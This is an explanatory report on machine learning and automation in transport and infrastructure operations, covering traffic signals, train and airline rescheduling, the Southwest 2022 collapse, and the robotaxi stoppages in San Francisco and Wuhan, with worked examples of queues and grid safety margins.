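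The November figures come from 24 Канал's *Автопілот для фури коштує як живий водій*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch. According to the report, one customer will pay Kodiak 97 cents per mile its system drives, slightly more than the 90 to 92 cents a human driver costs. The customer expects to gain because the trucks don't need to stop for rest and could each cover 225,000 miles a year. Together, three such trucks would cover more miles in a year than Aurora's total so far.

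Rules written for human drivers remain an obstacle for driverless trucks. When a truck breaks down on a US highway, the driver has to place warning triangles on the road, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Federal regulators now allow driverless trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Truck safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association strongly object, according to Land Line, which the association publishes. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules.

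### Containers in ports

Driverless vehicles operated in ports long before they appeared on public roads. A container terminal in Rotterdam introduced them in 1993, in a closed area where a central program could control all the traffic. This kind of automation follows rules and does not need machine learning.

Predictions matter more when cranes stack the containers. Suppose a terminal stacks four containers and expects a truck to collect the bottom one last. If that truck arrives first, the crane has to move three containers to reach the bottom one. At two minutes a move, the truck waits six minutes longer, and so does every truck behind it. A learned system that predicts collection times can reduce these extra moves, but an optimiser that relies too heavily on those predictions may bury containers that turn out to be urgent.

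### The attack on Blue Yonder

A warehouse can also lose access to its software. On 21 November 2024, ransomware began disrupting the servers that Blue Yonder, an Arizona supply-chain software company, uses to run programs for its customers. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms* reports that Blue Yonder had more than 3,000 customers and that its products use machine learning to model demand. The disruption came from an attack on a supplier, not a model error, and the functions that customers reported losing were mostly routine ones, such as staff schedules and warehouse records.

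Starbucks lost its system for scheduling staff and recording their hours. The attack affected about 11,000 shops in North America (ASIS International, *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*). Managers worked out pay by hand from scheduled shifts (Jackson, 2024, *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack*), so it could be wrong for anyone who had stayed late or swapped a shift. Starbucks could process payroll again by the following Tuesday (ABC News, *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*), and its cafés kept serving customers throughout.

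In Britain, the attack disrupted the systems supermarkets use to manage fresh-food warehouses. Morrisons switched to a backup process, but its deliveries still suffered. Sainsbury's restored its services within days, and the pen manufacturer BIC had limited shipping delays, according to The Record.

Starbucks could correct a wrong payment later, but fresh food spoils while staff look for it. To keep a fresh-food warehouse running by hand, a grocer needs a recent copy of its stock records somewhere other than the supplier's servers, and enough staff who know how to work from it.

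## Traffic signals, trains and airline schedules

Traffic signal controllers decide which road goes next, railways decide which trains use which tracks and platforms, and airlines assign aircraft and crews to flights. Conventional software does most of this work. Learned systems control traffic signals on a few real roads, but for trains and aircraft they are mostly still at the research stage.

### How a traffic signal adapts

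Engineers divide a junction's traffic into phases, groups of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. A fixed-time signal gives each phase a set number of seconds, which engineers choose based on past traffic counts. An actuated signal has detectors, such as cameras or wire loops under the road, and extends a green while vehicles keep arriving. An adaptive signal uses its detectors to estimate the queue on each approach, then chooses the next phase or recalculates the timings.

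One well-known rule, called max pressure, adds up the following quantity for every movement in a phase and gives the green to the phase with the highest total:

s × (a − b)

Here a is the number of vehicles waiting, b is the number already queuing on the road they would enter, and s is the rate at which vehicles can cross. In an invented example, 12 cars wait on a main road with 10 more queuing beyond the junction, and 6 wait on a side street with none queuing ahead. If s is 1 for both, the main road scores 2 and the side street scores 6. The side street goes first, because cars from the main road would soon have nowhere to go.

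That rule involves no learning. A reinforcement-learning controller learns to choose signal phases much as the programs described earlier learn to switch a grid, but it is rewarded for reducing delay.

Google's Green Light has less authority than either because it only recommends timings. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, the system infers a signal's existing timings from Google Maps driving data, models how traffic flows through the junction and suggests changes, such as a few more seconds of green for one approach. The city's engineers accept or reject each suggestion.

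In North America, the roadside cabinet also contains an independent unit, often called a conflict monitor. It measures the voltage supplied to the lamps to detect which greens are on, and checks them against a list of greens that may be on together. If two conflicting greens come on, the monitor overrides the controller in less than a second and sets the junction to flashing lights. A badly trained controller could still cause long queues, but should not be able to send crossing traffic into the junction at the same time. The monitor cannot help when the lights have no power, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

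*MDRC* (2026) describes a prototype in which a learned program recommends a traffic signal phase, and a roadside computer checks the phase and its timing before passing it to a commercial controller.

### Results from real roads

Published field results for learned signal control are scarce. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic fell by about 30 percent when an AI-based controller ran a busy junction in real time, at a cost to the city of 30 cents an hour. This was a before-and-after comparison at a single junction, so school holidays, roadworks or the weather could have affected the result. A junction with poor timings to begin with also leaves more room for improvement.

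Green Light has spread much further. Google (2025) counted 18 cities using it in May 2025, including Boston, which had it at 114 junctions, and the company now reports more than 100 cities. Google claims a "potential" for up to 30 percent fewer stops and 10 percent lower emissions. These are early figures from coordinated junctions, and the emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. Both are best read as estimates of what a good site might gain.

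Google's researchers also studied timing changes at more than 9,900 junctions in ten cities over 40 days and found that many increased delay. The study covered timing changes in general, not Green Light specifically, but it shows why a city should measure traffic again after accepting a recommendation. Google sends engineers an analysis a few weeks after each change.

The largest field trial of reinforcement learning among these examples set speed limits on a motorway. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, trained programs in a simulator, then used them to run 67 speed-limit controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. In six months the system made about 35 million decisions, or more than two a second, far too many for staff to approve individually.

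Preliminary data showed a 26 percent fall in the crash rate and a 50 percent fall in secondary crashes, which happen in the queue behind an earlier crash. Crash numbers vary a lot from one half-year to the next, so confirming the safety gain will take a longer record. The trial is stronger evidence that a learned controller can operate on a public road for months than that it reduces crashes. The controller's task was fairly forgiving, though, because drivers can still brake if the posted limit is unsuitable.

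### Results from simulators

Simulated gains are easier to find and often larger. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller at one simulated junction cut average delay by 46.3 percent compared with fixed timings and by 34.4 percent compared with actuated control. By those figures, actuated control alone would have cut delay by about 18 percent compared with fixed timings. A city that replaced fixed timings with a learned controller could therefore credit machine learning with some gains that ordinary detectors would have delivered.

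Comparisons with a well-tuned alternative are more informative. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with optimised actuated control and found 11 to 32 percent less delay, depending on the traffic movement. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (2024), Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues found reductions of 4.9 to 19.9 percent for a corridor of several junctions in Coral Gables, Florida. Both studies used simulated traffic, so neither shows how the systems would perform after months of detector wear and roadworks.

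### When detectors fail or traffic changes

A vehicle detector that always reports a vehicle keeps giving green time to an empty street, while one that never reports a vehicle may leave drivers waiting indefinitely unless the controller gives them a green light anyway. Engineers usually deal with a known failure by treating the approach as permanently occupied or by returning the whole junction to a fixed-time plan. Either fallback wastes some green time but ensures that every driver eventually gets a green light.

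A detector that misses only some vehicles is harder to notice. Suppose the side street's detector in the earlier example picks up one car in six. The side street then scores 1 instead of 6, so the main road goes first. If the main road's score stays at 2, the side street waits until about 18 cars have queued.

*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tested this kind of fault in simulation. A controller that relied only on queue detectors did much worse as the detectors missed a larger share of vehicles. The number of lanes with faulty detectors mattered far less. Adding data transmitted by the vehicles themselves made the controller less sensitive to detector faults, since it no longer depended on one kind of sensor.

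Software can also try to fill in the missing readings. *MDRC* tested this on a morning-peak recording from a real junction by switching off half the detector channels and reconstructing them from the rest. A real flood or power fault might disable neighbouring detectors together, leaving less data for the reconstruction.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly how traffic signal controllers perform when conditions differ from training. They trained controllers in one simulated environment and moved them to another with a controlled change, such as failed detectors, snow or slower responses from the signal. Every type of change worsened performance, and slower signal responses worsened it most. The controller made a decision every 10 seconds, but its command took 20 to 60 seconds to take effect, by which time the queues had changed.

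The same team compared 18 ways of making controllers more robust. Several handled delay well by predicting the queues at the time a command would take effect. For the other problems, a method that helped at one junction could make things worse at another, and when detectors failed, the controller sometimes did better without any of the methods. A city can't assume that a controller that proved robust elsewhere will work well on its own streets.

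When traffic changes suddenly, such as when a stadium empties or a bridge closes, an actuated signal simply extends the busy green, up to a maximum. A learned controller may do better if it has trained on similar surges, but its choices are hard to predict if it hasn't. Engineers can limit the damage by setting a maximum wait for every approach.

### Rebuilding a railway timetable

When a train breaks down, staff have to decide which trains wait, which take another route and which platforms they use. Two trains, A and B, that need the same stretch of track must pass through it at least h minutes apart. If t is the time each one enters, then either:

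t(B) ≥ t(A) + h, or t(A) ≥ t(B) + h

Each pair of trains that share track adds a choice about which goes first. Eight trains can pass through a junction in 40,320 orders. If each can also use any of three platforms, there are 6,561 ways to assign the platforms and about 265 million combinations of order and platform. A good optimiser can rule out many of these without checking each one, but a choice at one station affects arrivals at the next, so the problem grows much faster than the number of trains.

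Learned methods can shrink the search. *A state reduction approach for learning-based model predictive control for train rescheduling* (2025) describes earlier work in which a neural network made the either-or choices and a conventional optimiser then solved the much easier problem of calculating the times. But if the network picks a bad order, the optimiser can only find the best times for that order.

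*Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the optimiser reopen some of the options that the learned model has removed. In tests on real disruptions at station areas, the method matched or beat a recent conventional method within 60 seconds in more than 80 percent of cases. That figure includes ties, so learning may have improved the plan in far fewer cases.

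A more radical approach gives each train its own learned program. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to develop these programs. The goal is to get as many trains as possible to their destinations without deadlock, which occurs when, for example, two trains face each other on a single track and neither can move until the other does. Railways now often divide this work among human operators, each responsible for one area.

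### Why signalling keeps its safety logic separate

On most modern railways, the software that chooses the order of trains cannot turn a signal green by itself. It sends a request to the interlocking, a separate safety system. The interlocking turns the signal green only after checking that the track is clear, locking the points (the movable rails that direct a train) and confirming that no conflicting route is in use. Engineers design the interlocking to fail safe, so a broken track circuit makes the line appear occupied and the signal stays red.

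The separation lets engineers test the two parts to different standards. The interlocking's rules are fixed and fairly simple for a given track layout, so engineers can check them exhaustively or even prove that they prevent conflicting routes. Nobody can do the same for every timetable that an optimiser or neural network might produce. The railway can also update its scheduling software without changing the part that prevents collisions.

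An interlocking is in effect an action filter, and like other action filters it can block a dangerous request but can't improve a bad plan. If a plan led to a deadlock, the trains would be safe, but passengers could still wait for hours.

Railways also have a safe state, since stopping every train normally prevents a collision. Grid operators have no equivalent, because disconnecting everything would cause the blackout they are trying to avoid. An airline can keep aircraft on the ground, but each cancelled flight leaves an aircraft and a crew in the wrong place for their next flight.

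### Aircraft and crews

An airline recovering from a disruption has to give every flight an aircraft, a captain, a first officer and cabin crew. If any aircraft and any complete crew could take any flight, the airline could assign ten aircraft and ten crews to ten flights in about 13 trillion ways.

Legal limits on crew working hours rule out many of these options. A pilot whose shift must end at 10 p.m. cannot take a flight that lands at 11, even if the aircraft is ready. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) describes the combined problem as much more complex than recovering aircraft alone, partly because of these rules. Researchers have used machine learning to reduce the problem's size, much as they have for trains. Many methods still handle aircraft first and crews afterwards, which is faster but can produce a plan that no available crew can fly.

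### The Southwest collapse of December 2022

Southwest Airlines had this problem on a huge scale. On 21 December 2022, a winter storm reached Denver, its largest station, and the next day it reached Chicago Midway, its second largest. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, told the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that it cancelled almost all its Denver flights until the morning of 23 December and its Midway flights until that night.

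A quarter of Southwest's flight crews started and ended their work at those two airports. Crews usually worked three-day sequences of flights across the country, so a crew that couldn't leave Denver on Thursday left flights in other cities without staff on Friday and Saturday. Schedulers used reserve crews to fill the gaps, but the storm moved east and caused more cancellations.

Southwest used separate programs to repair its schedule. One, Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers, and another, SkySolver, assigned crews. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, said in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that Baker took little account of crews and that its plans could conflict with SkySolver's.

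By 24 December, cancellations were coming faster than staff could update the crew records. Watterson told senators that the crew software kept working but could not reassign crews without current information about them. Staff had to find out where crew members were and match them to flights by hand. Crews calling in for instructions spent hours on hold, Murray testified, and the delays left more flights without crews.

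In a hypothetical case where 300 schedule changes arrive every hour and staff can process 200, the backlog reaches 1,000 changes after ten hours. A faster optimiser would not help, because it would be using records that were hours out of date. The backlog shrinks only if staff process changes faster or fewer arrive.

To reduce the number of changes, Southwest decided on 26 December to cut its schedule for the next three days from about 4,000 daily departures to about 1,500, according to its own review (Southwest Airlines, 2023). It flew empty aircraft to where it needed them and returned to a normal schedule on 30 December. Murray counted 517 empty flights and argued that the mass cancellation separated more crews from their aircraft.

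Official accounts differ slightly on how many flights Southwest cancelled during the 2022 holidays. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) found that the airline "cancelled or significantly delayed over 16,900 flights" between 21 December and 2 January, affecting more than two million passengers. The department's press release, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), describes all 16,900 as cancelled. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement Ahead of Southwest Hearing* gives 16,700 cancellations, the same number as the pilots' union. The order's wording is the safest to use because it is the formal finding.

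The $140 million penalty was for poor customer service, late flight notices and slow refunds. The department closed its separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding, and did not rule in the order on why the crew system fell behind. The technical explanation therefore comes mainly from the airline and the union, which had reasons to stress different causes. Southwest emphasised the storm, frozen equipment and poor communication between teams. Murray blamed years of underinvestment and pointed out that other airlines had used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble.

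Both accounts describe conventional optimisers, and neither attributes the collapse to machine learning. But a recovery system built with machine learning would also have needed accurate crew locations, and its training data might not have included a disruption of that size. Any recovery system depends on how quickly people and other software can update its data, and an airline can test this before a crisis by simulating a day with thousands of cancellations.

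Southwest's supplier later upgraded the crew software to handle large backlogs of broken schedules. By December 2025, the airline had spent $112.4 million on its network control centre, including tools for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule after disruptions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the cash penalty in return. The department noted that Southwest had ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025.

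That ranking is weak evidence that the new tools would cope with another such storm. Southwest also ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, the month after the collapse, before it had made most of the improvements.

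## Driverless taxi fleets and the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Southwest's schedulers fell behind because changes arrived faster than they could process them. A driverless taxi company can have the same problem, because its cars sometimes stop and send staff a request for help, and it has far fewer staff than cars. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut caused so many requests at once that staff could not keep up. In March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. As of September, neither the company nor the authorities had explained why.

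### What each car carries and what the fleet shares

A driverless taxi has cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Learned models identify traffic lights, vehicles and people, predict how the vehicles and people will move, and help choose a path. The car also compares what it senses with a stored map of lanes, kerbs and signals. All of this runs on the car's own computer because a car that had to wait for a distant server might not brake in time.

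A central dispatch program assigns passengers to cars and sends idle cars to a depot or a busy district. When a driverless car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request to remote assistance, where human staff reply with guidance. The mobile network carries the dispatch instructions, the requests and the replies. If remote assistance can't resolve the problem, a recovery crew has to go to the car and move it.

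Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told Congress that its remote assistants advise the cars and do not drive them. A car can reject their suggestions. Some staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but they had never done so outside training, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports.

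A broken camera stops one car, but many of the other parts serve the whole fleet or all its cars in a city:

| Part | What depends on it | Likely effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, brakes, onboard computer | One car | That car stops |
| Driving software and maps | Every car with the same version | Many cars make the same mistake |
| Mobile network | All cars in an area | Cars get no remote help or new instructions |
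| Dispatch servers | A city or the whole fleet | Cars get no new trips |
| Remote assistance | A city or the whole fleet | Cars that ask for help have to wait |
| Recovery crews | All cars in a city | Stranded cars stay where they are |

Cars in a fleet can also share their training. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, says it is using Apollo World, a model that simulates roads, to train its Apollo Go taxis (Reuters, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026).

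### How 70 people can support 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The cars were driving more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for roughly every 340 miles driven.

About half the agents are in Arizona and Michigan and the other half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 agents include an emergency team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, so fewer than 70 people answer routine questions.

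So few people can support so many cars because the cars normally need help at different times, much as drivers charge electric cars at different times. But a blackout puts hundreds of cars in front of dark traffic lights on the same evening, and many of them may send the same request for help.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 300 cars each cross 10 dark junctions an hour and ask for help at 10 percent of them. Together they send 300 requests an hour. If the staff can answer 240, they fall behind by 60 an hour. After one hour, a new request has 60 others ahead of it and waits 60/240 of an hour, or 15 minutes. More generally:

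wait = t × (a − s) / s

Here a is the number of requests per hour, s is the number staff can answer per hour, and t is the number of hours since the overload began. After two hours, the wait is 30 minutes. If the cars had sent requests at only 7 percent of junctions, staff would have received 210 an hour and answered most of them promptly.

The formula assumes that 300 cars keep moving, for instance because the dispatch program keeps sending more into the area. In a fixed fleet of 300, waiting cars send no new requests. The queue would then level off at 60 cars, because the other 240 would send requests only as fast as the staff could answer them. A fifth of the fleet would still be stopped at junctions, each car for 15 minutes at a time.

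Stalled cars can also create new problems for the cars behind them. If these problems raised the share of crossings with a request from 10 to 15 percent, the queue would level off at 140 cars and the wait at 35 minutes.

The company can shorten the queue by adding staff, having each car send fewer requests or taking cars off the road. In the original example, a fleet of 225 cars instead of 300 would send 225 requests an hour, which the staff could handle. But cars may have to cross more dark junctions on their way to a depot.

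### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune). Many traffic lights went dark, and the city advised residents to stay home.

In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for a reply. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power.

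The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. At around 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came so late, though it coincided with nightfall. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

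The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car, under the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to go and move the car.

The 829 taxis in the area averaged nearly two of these stops each, but some accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 taxis had stalled. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It did not publish how long the stops lasted, but each lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total.

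### What the city recorded

San Francisco's agencies found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Fast Company found that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site.

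Three incidents directly affected the fire department. The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo car so other units could get through. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a building fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo to have the car moved was still on hold ten minutes later.

Waymo has a telephone line for the emergency services. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These dispatchers also answer emergency calls from the public, and the number of those calls was about 40 percent above average that day. Most of them were unrelated to driverless cars.

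San Francisco received the most incident reports between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the roads, because stalled cars still needed a response from remote staff or a recovery crew.

Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency staff had moved one of its cars, while the city counted at least four. The city's count may also be too low, because its staff were too busy to record everything. More fundamentally, nobody can fully separate the delays the cars caused from those the blackout would have caused anyway. The evidence is strongest for individual incidents, such as the ambulance, where dispatch records give the times.

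There had also been problems with the telephone line before the blackout. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Waymo's account and its critics

Three days after the blackout, Waymo stressed in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, there would have been at most 23 stops for every 100 crossings, and the true rate was lower. Waymo blamed the delays on a sudden concentration of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and said it was changing them to suit the fleet's current size.

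Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, also thought the cars' software had probably not failed. He told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

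Waymo's figures support much of that criticism. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and in the invented example a 15-minute queue formed within an hour. Waymo has since added an alert to staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they send fewer requests.

The second change shows that the cars' behavior partly caused the staffing problem. A learned driving system sends staff more questions when it is less certain, and if a rule makes it wait for an answer, the car obstructs traffic until one comes. But nothing Waymo or the city has published indicates that the cars commonly mistook dark signals for working ones.

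It is less clear whether the mobile network also failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, pointed out that a complete loss of wireless communication would have left the cars without remote help, but he had not asked Waymo whether it had a backup connection.

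The large number of requests shows that many cars could still reach the staff, so the network cannot have failed everywhere, but there could still have been dead spots. A car with no signal would not have added a request to the queue, and Waymo's total would not distinguish its stop from the others. Waymo does not say in either of its accounts whether any cars lost contact.

Smith also suggested that the company might have handled the queue of requests badly. If five of its cars are waiting in a single lane, answering the fourth achieves nothing until the first three have moved, so staff who take requests strictly in order of arrival may waste much of their time. Waymo later told the city that it had introduced a system for prioritising problems.

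Smith also objects more broadly to how the industry classifies such cars. Its standard, SAE J3016, distinguishes level 4 vehicles, which can reach a safe state without a person's help, from level 3 vehicles, which may need someone to take over. A car that waits for advice in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not simply stop, arguably belongs in level 3.

Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. It blamed the surge in requests for both the slow replies to its cars and the slow answers on its emergency line. SFCTA reports that the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car in operation. Its worldwide figure of 70 agents was already public, but that figure does not show how many were on duty on the evening of the blackout. Without that number, outsiders cannot work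 out how much extra capacity Waymo would have needed.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Unlike the San Francisco stoppage, the one in Wuhan had no blackout or other obvious outside cause. At 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday, police began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer put the number of stopped taxis at 100 or more. Later reports range from about 80 to about 200.

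Some of the cars stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, which have no traffic lights and carry fast traffic. Stopping there is dangerous because a following driver travelling at 70 kilometres an hour covers almost 20 metres every second. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were too frightened to get out with vehicles passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

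Passengers' attempts to get help had mixed results. One saw a message saying staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, he pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and eventually got out by himself. A passenger named Lu told reporters that the SOS button did not work and that the car's screen kept ending his calls. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reports that after nearly two hours his car drove itself to the side of the elevated road, where he stayed until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

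Police said nobody was injured. Reports conflict on whether there were any collisions. EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) says there were none, but several other outlets describe cars running into the back of stopped taxis.

### The missing explanation

The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. On 2 April, a city transport official said that the authorities would publish their findings. By 23 July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause in any detail (The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026)). As of 5 September, Baidu had still not explained the failure or its repairs, according to FintecDaily, a Chinese financial technology site.

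Two explanations have circulated, both unconfirmed. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng claims, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. Customer service staff did tell passengers there was a network problem, but such staff often have little information during a failure.

The other explanation is that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. Nikkei Asia attributed this to an unnamed source, according to Carscoops. NOWnews, a Taiwanese outlet, describes it as a preliminary finding and says that investigators expected to finish their report by the end of May.

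These accounts are hard to reconcile, because in one the cars stopped after losing contact with the company and in the other they stopped on its command. Passengers' experiences do not show which is correct. At least one SOS call got through, so the mobile network was working in some places, but Baidu's servers could still have failed. Lu's car could still drive after its long stop, which is consistent with either a restored connection or a cancelled command.

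What the Wuhan stoppage shows about AI depends on its cause. A lost connection would suggest a poor fallback, and a mistaken command would suggest weak controls on what engineers can send to a working fleet. Neither would require an error by the learned driving system. But no one has published a cause, so a fault in the driving software also remains possible.

The share of the fleet that stopped is uncertain too. The Los Angeles Times says Baidu had hundreds of taxis in Wuhan, while Caixin's summary gives more than 1,000. If 100 of 1,000 taxis stopped, investigators would also need to find out how many of the other 900 were on the road and why those kept going.

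### China's suspension of new permits

Baidu stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, central ministries told officials in cities with driverless taxis to carry out a full safety review, and China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles. Bloomberg reported this at the end of the month, citing people familiar with the matter (HK01).

The suspension stopped companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding to other cities. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were operating normally.

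The review ended in late June, and by 23 July the authorities had gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's taxis were available again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, according to ifeng. FintecDaily describes this as a limited restart on simpler suburban roads, and users in one of the districts waited a long time without getting a car.

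A draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require a car to respond sensibly with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to ifeng. Such a rule would address the unconfirmed cloud failure, but it would do less about a mistaken command, which a car might receive over a working connection.

### Later stoppages and recalls

Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 4,000 cars within a year of the blackout, according to GSMinfo, and bad weather has since caused further stoppages. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, but another car later drove into floodwater in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city on 18 November after cars blocked flooded streets.

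Those events show how hard it is to set the right level of caution. A car that drives into deep water endangers its passengers, but one that stops at every large puddle may block an ambulance. Extra remote staff can help with stopped cars, but they can't help a car that enters the water without first contacting them.

Cars also failed to stop on motorways when they should have. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from its motorways, and Waymo withdrew motorway rides in every city that had them. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

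Later that month, Waymo issued another recall, again through a software update, to correct how its cars handle closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, sees a pattern of the cars driving very well in ordinary conditions but having trouble with the unexpected. The problem with hand-directed junctions matters for the next blackout, because police in San Francisco had to direct traffic when the signals went dark. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop would request help less often, but it could also drive off against an officer's signal.

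## How a failure spreads within a grid and into other networks

In the San Francisco blackout, a substation fire cut power to traffic lights, which left taxis waiting for remote help. Failures also spread within a grid, from one power line to the next.

### Three lines and a wrong rating

In an invented example, three identical lines carry 240 MW to a city, or 80 MW each. Each line can carry up to 120 MW. If a storm brings down one line, the other two carry 120 MW each, which is their limit. The city keeps its power, so the grid satisfies the N-1 rule.

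Suppose a model has overestimated the ratings, and each line can really carry only 108 MW. With all three lines in service, nothing looks wrong, because each carries 80 MW, well below both the estimated and the true rating. When the storm takes out one line, the other two must carry 120 MW each, 11 percent over their true limit. One of them trips, the last line has to carry all 240 MW and trips too, and the whole city loses power.

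Under the N-1 rule, the most that n identical lines with a limit of L can carry is:

(n − 1) × L

With the true limit of 108 MW, that is 216 MW. The operator was already 24 MW over it before the storm arrived.

An overloaded line often takes several minutes to fail. The current heats the metal, which expands and sags towards the ground or the nearest tree. Operators who notice in time can reduce the flow by changing which power plants run, or by cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

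### How optimisation uses up a safety margin

Wind and cold air cool a line, so its real limit changes with the weather. A fixed rating normally assumes hot, still conditions. If the fixed rating in the example were 100 MW, the operator would send no more than 200 MW to the city. If one line then failed, each remaining line would carry 100 MW. The cautious rating would leave a margin of 8 MW below the true limit, even if nobody planned it.

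A learned model that estimates ratings from the weather might put the limit at 120 MW instead. If the power at the far end of the lines is cheap, the dispatch optimiser then sends the full 240 MW. This makes electricity cheaper but uses up the margin, so an error that would have been harmless before can now cause a blackout.

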